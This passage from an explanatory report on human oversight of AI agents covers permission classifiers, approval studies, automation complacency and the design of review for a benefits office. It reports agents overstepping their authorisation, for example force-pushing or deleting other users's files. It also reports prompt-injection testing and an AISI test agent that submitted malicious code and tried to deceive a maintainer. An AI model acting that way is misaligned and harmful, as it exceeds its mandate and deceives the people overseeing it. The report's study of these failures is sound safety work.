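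In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the agent might then try a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. The classifier may treat the request as permission, even though it doesn't mention overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

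The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because these may contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier may lack information about who owns the job or branch that a command affects.

In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. By August, when it made the classifier the default, Anthropic had both improved it and measured how carefully people approve actions.

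### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's February study counted how often users interrupted an agent, and an experiment the company published in August 2026 measured how often people stop a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

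The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
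| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people and the classifier had missed commands independently, people would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused 6, and chance alone would produce a number that low in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments. The misses were *correlated*, meaning that a command that got past one was more likely than average to get past the other. Some commands were probably less obviously dangerous than others, which made both people and the classifier more likely to miss them. If the vendor used only a few different commands, a single deceptive one could explain much of the correlation.

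As with the two people who verify a face match, a second check adds less when its misses are correlated with the first's. With independent misses, the share of commands that got past both would be

11.0% × 86.4% = 9.5%

The person and the classifier both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4%. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Even this small gain depends on people reading prompts as carefully with a classifier behind them as without one.

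The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. The testers' overall rate of 13.6% therefore depends on how long the sessions were, and a developer who sees hundreds of prompts a day may do worse.

Claude Code's users reject 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A plan describes what the agent is about to do in terms that the user can compare with what they wanted, and the user reviews one plan rather than many separate prompts. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

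### How far the result applies

The testers had nothing to lose, because they were working on someone else's code in an environment built for the experiment. Some may have assumed, correctly, that a destructive command could do no damage there. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether a minority of careful people would have caught nearly all of them. Anthropic reported how often the testers and the classifier missed planted commands, but not how many harmless commands they stopped in the same sessions, so the two can't be fully compared.

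*From Delegation to Action Approval* found little sign that developers review more carefully when their own systems are at risk. Of the developers it surveyed, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Their odds of approving actions without close review were nearly three times those of the other developers, after adjustment for how much and how long they had used agents. Developers in safety-critical work also reported approving without close review more often than others did, for six of seven types of action. These are self-reports, and people who review carelessly may know of more incidents because they have caused some. Still, these findings give no reason to expect that a stake in the code would raise 13.6% to anywhere near 89%.

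People did much better on a different task. Yan asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. They had several advantages over Anthropic's testers: the prompts described each action in plain language, the decisions took only a couple of minutes in total, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious.

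In a second group, a model approved routine actions itself and referred the others to the person. It referred all 7 overreaching actions, along with 3 of the 11 that the task required. People then approved 46% of the overreaching actions. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all 7, but also the 3 necessary ones. A third group wrote rules in advance, but for 114 of the 140 rules they chose to have the assistant ask them each time. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about.

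Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. More than 80% of people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have welcomed. The model in this experiment was therefore better at detecting that an action went beyond the request, but the person was better placed to decide whether that mattered.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic advises. Manual sessions would then look worse even if both checks were equally good. The percentages also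 cover only flagged sessions, and the share of sessions flagged may differ between the modes. For example, if 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 classifier sessions were flagged, the same percentages would mean about 6 harmful manual sessions and 7 harmful classifier sessions per 10,000.

Two outside organisations tested the system against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built artificial attacks to find the classifier's weak points. After Anthropic made improvements, the classifier missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models with the classifier on, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average with the permission checks off. The effect of automated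 review was clearer in OpenAI's Codex, where it was associated with a fall in the success rate from 19% to about 6%.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, accepted that people tire of approval prompts and that the classifier is better than constant approval. But he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, as an isolated environment does.

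### Braking faster than a driver

Anthropic's testers had time to read the planted command, but in other settings, as in the Tempe crash, even an attentive person may barely have time to react. *Automatic emergency braking* uses radar or cameras to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't.

In January 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a joint programme of carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, published an analysis of cars from model years 2015 to 2023. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than comparable cars without it. The reduction was 46% for the oldest models and 52% for the newest. Systems that also detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by only 9%.

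All these cars had drivers, so the figures show that a driver with automatic braking is safer than a driver without it, not that the driver is unnecessary. But the brakes engage without the driver's approval, and a system that required it would lose most of its value.

Automatic braking's task is also easier than a permission classifier's. Hardly any driver wants to hit the car in front, so the software has to detect the danger but not work out what the driver intended. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were similar in this respect, since a "clearly dangerous" command is one that most users would refuse. The classifier does much worse when an action is dangerous only because of something the user had in mind.

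### When the request is vague

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Anthropic's classifier in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the request left open how far the agent could go. Of the actions that went too far, 81% got through. One reason is that the classifier doesn't check file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Even among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were different.

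Newer classifiers had the same problem. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on the same 128 tasks, using versions available that autumn. The classifier in Claude Code missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, the one in Codex missed 78 of 84, and the one in Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, missed 28 of 35. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

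Using a more capable model as the checker didn't help. Misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 on a repeat of the same 24 actions, but the stronger model had refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another set of tasks, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

The problem was missing information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of project tickets, without saying whose files it could delete. Under the answer key, it could delete only the user's own files, but it proposed deleting someone else's. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. A human stranger with the same information would also have had no basis for refusing them.

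Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. On those 132 actions, the products' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and their false alarm rates fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. In a separate comparison of nine models, showing the checker what earlier commands had returned cut the remaining misses from 9% to 2%. Those results can supply details that a command leaves out. For example, a command to cancel a job may give only the job's number, not its owner. Anthropic withholds those results from its classifier to protect against prompt injection, but this also causes the classifier to miss some harmful actions.

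Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. In 384 new runs with the added sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action, so the classifier had nothing to catch. However, the added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and a real user would have to think of the limits beforehand.

The person who typed a request knows whose files they meant, an advantage that a more capable model can't remove. Yang and colleagues didn't test human approvers, so the size of this advantage is unknown. Someone who approves 97 prompts in 100 is unlikely to use that knowledge on the fiftieth approval prompt of the afternoon, but they can use it at the start by adding a sentence to the request to specify whose files they mean.

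Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which makes sense for the same reason. The messages the classifier receives may not show how valuable a live database is or how many people depend on it. But the advice assumes careful review, and judging by the 13.6% figure, the usual stream of prompts doesn't seem to produce it. The testers' task differed from that of a person who reviews three production changes a week and has time to check each one.

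### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, a human reviewer stopped an agent's attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. To see the models' full abilities, it had given them internet access and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and tried to trick the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and rejected it. AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm.

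The maintainer was in a much better position than Anthropic's testers. An outside contribution to an open-source project normally waits until a maintainer accepts it, so it isn't merged if the maintainer does nothing. Maintainers also know their own code, can ask a contributor to explain a change, and will have to maintain whatever they accept. The agent's attempts at deception gave this maintainer more reason to be suspicious than a single line in a permission prompt would have.

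A single refusal doesn't establish how often maintainers catch such code, and because the filters were off, the incident isn't evidence that the maintainer did better than the filters would have. AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Automation also helped end the incident. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and staff shut down every run within an hour. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. The monitoring was not designed to follow the tests as they ran, so it could not detect the agent's behaviour earlier or block it.

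AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By the time it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) in October, it had tightened the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and was able to resume most of its testing. In an analysis of the agent's behaviour later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. An environment that meets this standard would stop malicious code before it reached a maintainer.

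## Can an automated control hide the need for human control?

Anthropic's permission classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a test where people approved most of them, so a developer who relies on it isn't necessarily careless. But a control can outperform people and still lead an organisation to believe that it needs them less than it does. The argument has four premises:

1. A control checks only for the failures that someone specified.
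2. People treat a pass as evidence about other failures, or as evidence that nobody needs to watch.
3. They then pay less attention, cut staff, take authority away from reviewers, or use the system more widely.
4. The harm that still gets through is the harm the control misses, and fewer people are looking for it.

If all four premises are true, the system is less controlled than it appears. The last premise largely follows from the other three, which need evidence of their own.

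### What a check covers

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to computer science's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out everything around it. Their main example is software that scores defendants to help a judge decide whom to release before trial. Its developer might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if the court uses the recommended thresholds, but judges don't follow the scores consistently.

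Suppose the software recommends releasing 70 of 100 defendants in each of two groups. The judge follows every recommendation for one group but detains 14 of the 70 in the other. The court then releases 70% of one group and 56% of the other, even though the software recommended the same rate for both. Selbst and colleagues conclude that fairness is a property of the court as a whole, and that testing the software alone cannot guarantee it.

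Controls on AI agents have a similar gap. *OSGuard* (2026) tests guardrails for agents that operate a computer, first on single actions and then on whole tasks with added hazards. The best guardrail classified 79.9% of the single actions correctly, but performance dropped substantially on actions from the riskier tasks. Many of those hazards depended on the state of the computer. For example, deleting a folder may be harmless unless the folder holds the only copy of something.

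*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that omit hazards they would otherwise report, because someone has asked them to look for something else. For example, a model asked only about fractures might leave a tumour out of its report.

The first premise is true of people as well as machines, since a radiologist looking for fractures can miss a tumour. It fits a selection-rate ratio, which measures one thing, better than a permission classifier, which has a much broader task.

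### Reading too much into a pass

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) uses satire to argue against relying on such checks. In it, a fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns elderly people into food. Its algorithm searches social media and communications data for people over 60 with few social connections, and drones collect them. The company invites researchers to audit the algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency, a common set of standards for judging algorithms.

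The audit finds that the algorithm is biased, selecting 44.6% of white men who are not transgender but under 4% of transgender and non-binary people of any race. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, it selects between 41% and 57% of every group. Those white men are as likely to die as before, and the gap has closed because the algorithm now selects far more people from the other groups. This counts as an improvement on any metric that only compares groups.

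To make the system accountable, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object. Anyone who objects speaks to a human operator, who can confirm or reverse the decision, and relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. To make the system transparent, the drone lists the variables the algorithm considered and the person's score on each.

This thought experiment shows that a system can meet all three standards and still be indefensible, because none of them covers whether the task should be done at all. Human oversight has the same limit, since the operator has the authority to overrule the machine and the killing continues. But the thought experiment can't show that people mistake meeting the standards for proof that a system is acceptable, because no reader would accept a company that kills the elderly. That mistake is more likely where reasonable people disagree about a system's purpose,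 as with software that screens welfare applicants for fraud. A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), describes a hypothetical language model that selects the victims according to whichever society's values the customer prefers.

In a 2018 essay, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum called "solving" bias a seductive diversion from the question of whether to build a system at all. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Balayn and Gürses found in 2021 that EU policy documents, including the proposed AI Act, relied too heavily on removing bias from data and models, which leaves complex political questions to the technicians who build the systems. But the final Act also requires human oversight, so lawmakers didn't treat a bias check as sufficient.

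Selbst and colleagues borrow the term *rhetorical closure* from the sociology of technology to explain how a partial check can end a debate. Rhetorical closure happens when the people involved describe a problem as solved and move on. If designers agree that fairness is a formula, they may assume that any system containing the formula is fair.

There is some evidence that people overlook the need for human control when an automated control is in place. In Balayn and colleagues' study of fairness toolkits, 12 of 30 participants took the software at face value. But people don't always stop questioning a system after good results. Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after one summer, although earlier tests had looked promising.

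With agents, people can make this mistake by judging a model by the harm that gets past its guardrails. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this the guardrail fallacy. In one set of tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82%, but the test environment blocked half of them, so the rate of completed violations was 41%. Someone who counted only completed violations would miss half of the attempts, which matters if the guardrail later fails or the agent finds another route. The test shows how the mistake could arise, but not how many people make it.

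### Do people relax behind a safeguard?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman evaluated US safety standards for car features such as seat belts. He argued that drivers of safer cars would drive more aggressively, an effect now known as *risk compensation*, and concluded that the standards had achieved nothing overall. Later researchers proved his results wrong, according to *Give PrEP a chance* (2019), which criticises the use of risk compensation in HIV prevention.

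Research on bicycle helmets is mixed. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), volunteers wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets scored significantly higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although the test involved no danger that a helmet could reduce.

The effect is harder to find on real roads. Walker had argued that drivers behave differently around cyclists who wear helmets, but *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* (2013) re-analysed his data and found no support in it for risk compensation. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) cites one study in which men, but not women, cycled faster with a helmet and another in which helmets made no difference to speed. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury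 prevention* (2023) concludes that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any extra risk-taking by cyclists who wear helmets.

Overseers may have more reason to relax than cyclists do. A reckless cyclist is the one who gets hurt, but someone who stops reading permission prompts saves effort immediately and may never suffer the consequences.

Experiments with AI give some support to this worry. In the British breast-screening study, readers who used the AI missed many cancers that it had failed to mark and that they would have found without it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and another in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its errors. Explanations and transparency, which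 designers add to help overseers, weakened oversight in these experiments.

A tool can also change what people pay attention to. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations in simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Selbst and colleagues note that a sentence can serve at least seven purposes, including rehabilitation and retribution, and that a risk score measures only one of them.

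Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant is closer to the oversight of agents, and its results are less worrying. People who saw only the actions a model referred to them blocked nearly as large a share of overreaching actions as people who reviewed every action, and the difference could be due to chance.

A control might even improve people's attention if it refers suspicious actions to them instead of silently blocking them. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful and a control silently blocks 8 of them. The person watching the remaining 992 actions has only 2 harmful ones to find, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the control instead refers 30 suspicious actions to the person, including those 8, the person has far less to read, and more than a quarter of it is harmful.

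There is little evidence for the third premise. None of these experiments compared what the same overseers caught when supervising the same agent with and without a filter. They also don't show whether organisations cut staff or use a system more widely after a control passes its tests. Anthropic stopped requiring step-by-step approval by default after its classifier outperformed people, but it had measured how well both performed, so this isn't a clear example of misplaced confidence.

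### When a second safeguard backfires

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan's 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. The comparison is useful because an organisation that adds a filter to human review is also adding a second safeguard.

A new safeguard can disable the others. Sagan's example, reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is a jet engine that catches fire and destroys the others. He assumes that 40% of engine failures do this. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing, an unrealistically high figure that keeps the arithmetic simple, it has a 4% chance of destroying the aircraft and a 6% chance of merely stopping. With one engine, the aircraft crashes 10% of the time. A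 second engine lowers this to 8.2%, because the aircraft can keep flying if one engine merely stops. A third raises it to 11.5%, because the extra chance of a fire outweighs the benefit of another spare.

People may also make less effort when they know that others are checking, which Sagan calls "social shirking". The design researcher Don Norman gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem.

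Finally, a safeguard can encourage people to take more risks. Sagan cites childproof caps on aspirin bottles, which he says led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. He also applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket after both of the joint's rubber seals, or O-rings, failed in the cold. The night before the launch, four managers at the booster's manufacturer supported postponing it but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal.

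This is unusually good evidence for the third premise, because the managers gave the backup as a reason to go ahead. But it is only one decision, and others have explained it differently. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed a culture in which engineers had to prove that a launch was extremely unsafe before anyone would stop it.

Sagan showed that extra guards could reduce security, but not that they usually do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, noted that nobody had published data on the size of these effects and that the result depends heavily on the model. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are 0% effective. If the reduction is instead 15% of the current level, six guards together are about 91%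 effective.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Adding guards made the facility less secure when some of them might secretly be working for the attackers, and shirking made that problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause extra guards to reduce security, but it left the facility more vulnerable to traitors. The simulation was not based on field data, but it suggests that complacency is most dangerous when safeguards can fail together, as when the same commands fool both a filter and an overseer.

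### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software meant to help keep Boeing's 737 MAX under control contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The software, MCAS, adjusted the stabiliser, a surface on the tail that helps raise or lower the nose. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, Boeing assumed that MCAS could handle the routine task while pilots dealt with anything less straightforward. But MCAS sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots, who had little information about the system and inadequate training, hesitated or struggled to override it.

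The case supports the institutional part of the third premise. Boeing's design relied on pilots to step in, but they lacked the knowledge to do it well. The case also gives some support to the first premise, because MCAS performed one specified task and people had to do the rest.

The MCAS case doesn't show that a safeguard makes people relax, since the pilots had come to distrust MCAS. The European Data Protection Supervisor calls the problem overreliance on automation, which seems to describe Boeing better than the pilots. The case also doesn't fit the fourth premise and is closer to Sagan's burning engine, because the danger came from what MCAS did rather than from something it missed.

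### When does a control make things worse?

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions and people working without an automated control catch 40% of them. The organisation then adds a control that catches 80%, and people see only what it lets through.

| | Harmful actions | Control stops | People stop | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, catching 40% | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 600 |
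| With the control, people still catching 40% | 1,000 | 800 | 80 | 120 |
| With the control, people catching 5% | 1,000 | 800 | 10 | 190 |
| The same, with four times the use | 4,000 | 3,200 | 40 | 760 |

If the organisation expects 120 harmful actions to get through and the true number is 190, it has a false sense of security, but it is still much safer than when 600 got through. The control makes things worse only in the last row, and that requires both wider use and less attention from people. If people kept catching 40%, four times the use would let through 480 harmful actions, which is still fewer than the original 600.

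More generally, let *h* be the share of harmful actions that people caught before, *c* the share the control catches, *r* the share of the remainder that people still catch, and *g* the factor by which wider use multiplies the number of harmful actions. The control reduces total harm if

*g* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*) < 1 − *h*

In the example, use would have to grow about 3.2 times before the control did more harm than good. If use doesn't grow, a control that catches more than people used to catch can't increase the harm, even if everyone stops checking.

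An automated control is riskier when it is weaker than the people it assists. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who notices 80% of hazards and an AI that notices 70%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 6%. But if the researcher becomes less careful and catches less than a third of what the AI misses, together they miss more than the 20% the researcher would miss alone.

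Suppose, using figures from the breast-screening study, that readers find 71% of all cancers unaided and 39% of those the AI leaves unmarked, and that they accept every correct mark. The AI then has to mark more than about 52% of cancers to reduce the number missed. A good enough control can therefore be worthwhile even if it greatly reduces human attention.

The inequality also addresses the objection that people were already paying little attention. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so there was little human protection to lose. With a classifier that blocks 89%, use would have to grow nearly eightfold to cancel the benefit, even if people stopped reading prompts. The benefit could disappear when requests are vague. In Ji and colleagues' test, the classifier caught only about 30% of the out-of-scope actions it checked. If attentive users would have caught more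 but stopped looking, the classifier would have made things worse. The study did not measure what users would have caught.

*r* covers only the actions that the control misses, so it needs to be estimated with care. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier would have allowed, even though they weren't relying on a classifier. So if reviewers' catch rate falls after an organisation installs a filter, that doesn't necessarily mean they have become careless.

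The calculation counts all harms equally, as any simple miss rate does. It also leaves out harm caused by the control itself, which belongs on the left-hand side and can be serious, as the 737 MAX shows. Finally, it ignores the benefits of wider use. In the last row of the table, total harm is higher than before, but harm per task is less than a third of its earlier level. If the additional tasks replace a more dangerous way of doing the same work, society may be better off with 760 harmful actions than with 600.

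Automated controls are also easier to improve than human attention, because developers can update a control once they have measured what it misses. Anthropic improved its classifier this way after Apollo Research's attacks on it.

### The same argument against human oversight

Green makes a similar argument about people. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. He found that most research suggested people could not reliably do what the policies required. The policies therefore gave lawmakers and the public a false sense of security and made it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms.

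One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required that judges receive warnings and use their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, all the court's concerns apply. He argues that if the court didn't trust COMPAS on its own, it had little evidence that a judge's oversight would make it trustworthy.

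Green also thinks that human oversight lets senior officials avoid blame. Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to put such a system into use.

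Green's argument is better supported on one point than the argument about automated controls. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risk. More favorable attitudes don't always lead to wider use, but the evidence suggests that a human safeguard can make a system more popular without making it safer.

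Increased use can cancel the benefit of a weak safeguard more easily than that of a strong one. If an overseer is the only check on a system and catches 13.6% of harmful actions, a 16% increase in use is enough to cancel the benefit. For a control that catches 89%, use would have to grow to about nine times its original level.

Green's pessimism about people is too strong as a general rule. Clinicians who read knee scans with an AI did better than clinicians or the AI alone, and Jobindex's recruiters contacted a more balanced mix of men and women than its algorithm recommended. Green himself accepts that human oversight could improve and calls the extent an open question. He also doesn't want governments to hand decisions over to algorithms. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval.

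### Which version of the argument survives?

The argument is sound as a claim about mistaken beliefs. An organisation will overestimate its protection if it assumes that a control works as well in use as in tests, or that people will still catch the same share of what it misses. This can happen even when the control has made the system much safer. But a developer who knows that a classifier lets through 11% of clearly dangerous commands, and more when the request is vague, can rely on it without overestimating the protection it gives.

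The claim that automated controls increase harm is much weaker. It holds only if the control catches less than people did, the system is used much more, or the control itself causes harm. Each of these can happen, but the studies of attention don't show that they usually do. Anyone who makes this claim about a particular system should be able to say which applies and roughly how large the effect is.

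Whether a system is legitimate depends on what it is for and who has agreed to it. If Logan-Nolan's algorithm became better at finding lonely old people, its miss rate would fall and more people would die. Purpose and consent also matter in deciding whether police should use facial recognition or a city should screen welfare applicants for fraud. People may reject such a system even if it rarely makes a mistake, but they then have to defend their view of its purpose, because evidence that its safeguards are weak would not settle whether it should be used.

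## How can an organisation make human control real and check that it works?

Suppose a benefits office wants an AI agent to handle claims. The agent will read applications, ask for missing documents, calculate what each claimant is owed and propose a decision. People can't review all of these actions with equal care, so the office has to decide, for each kind of action, what a person should check and what software should check. Announcing that a person will be "in the loop" leaves most of this undecided.

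### Dividing the work

The office should begin by listing everything the agent could do with its access, including things nobody wants it to do. An agent that can write to the payment system can change a claimant's bank details, even if that has nothing to do with its job. For each action, the office should then ask whether someone can reverse it, how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly the harm would follow, and whether the right decision takes judgement or just a clear rule.

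The answers point to one of four arrangements:

- A *fixed prohibition* suits actions that the agent never needs to take and that could do serious harm. It works best if the agent has no password for the system concerned.
- An *automated check* suits actions that a clear rule can sort into right and wrong, especially when there are too many for people to read.
- *Human approval* suits actions that take judgement, could do serious or lasting harm, and can wait.
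- *Later review* of a sample suits actions that do little harm before someone can reverse them.

For the benefits office, the result might look like this:

| Action | Reversible? | Harm from a mistake | How fast | Judgement | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a claimant's bank details | Rarely, once money has gone | High | Days | Little | Fixed prohibition |
| Pay a claim that the office has granted | Partly | High | Days | Little | Automated check of amount and account |
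| Grant a simple claim in full | Partly | Moderate | Days | Little | Automated check, then later review |
| Refuse or reduce a claim | On appeal | High | Weeks | Much | Human approval |
| Demand repayment | On appeal | High | Weeks | Much | Human approval |
| Ask for a missing document | Yes | Low | Weeks | Little | Later review |

The office should judge how reversible a decision is by its effect on the claimant. It can correct a wrongful refusal in its own records within a minute, but the claimant may already have missed a rent payment.

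Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, in effect mistakenly let a rule decide when to demand repayment from welfare recipients. It compared tax records with the income that recipients had reported, and a discrepancy often led to a debt notice without adequate human review.

A claim can also move from one row to another. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests that a welfare system should alert a person, and if necessary hand over the case, when income records conflict with what the claimant declared or when hardship is undocumented. It warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and carry on because nobody built a way for it to hand the case over. The office should therefore write these triggers as rules outside the agent.

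Automated checks also need to be tested. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who recreated failures to see whether the matching tests would catch them, explaining, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Several of the project's backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened without checking that a usable backup existed. A benefits office would make the same mistake if it checked that the agent had generated a letter but not that the letter contained the right amount.

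### What reviewers need, and what it costs

Suppose 12,000 cases a month fall under the two rows that require approval. The four conditions for effective oversight (causal power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions) have practical equivalents here.

Reviewers need information that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent overlooked a doctor's letter, its summary will leave the letter out, and a reviewer who reads only that summary may find it coherent without being able to tell that anything is missing. The reviewer also needs the application, the documents and a log of what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend comparing the agent's summaries with the raw log to find where they differ.

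Reviewers need enough skill to decide a claim themselves, and they need to have seen the agent fail. The EDPS recommends including real failures in training and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias.

They also need the authority to stop a case without being penalised for it. Robodebt's staff could in theory overrule its debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices they issued, and many staff processed them without proper review. According to EDPS, local managers in some Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. A benefits office that sets a daily quota should count stopped cases towards it.

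Time is the easiest of these needs to cost. If a proper review takes 10 minutes, then

12,000 reviews × 10 minutes = 120,000 minutes = 2,000 hours a month

A full-time reviewer might have 140 hours a month for reviewing, after leave, training and breaks. Dividing 2,000 hours of review by 140 gives 14.3, so the office needs 15 people. If it hires five, each case gets three and a half minutes, regardless of policy. The 10 minutes per case is an assumption, which the office should test by timing careful reviews of cases whose errors it already knows.

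### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Even a fully staffed team may get worse at oversight. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who leave a task to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, doubt a conclusion or work through a problem, so their skill and alertness decline. They also lose track of what the agent is doing and are badly prepared to step in when it fails.

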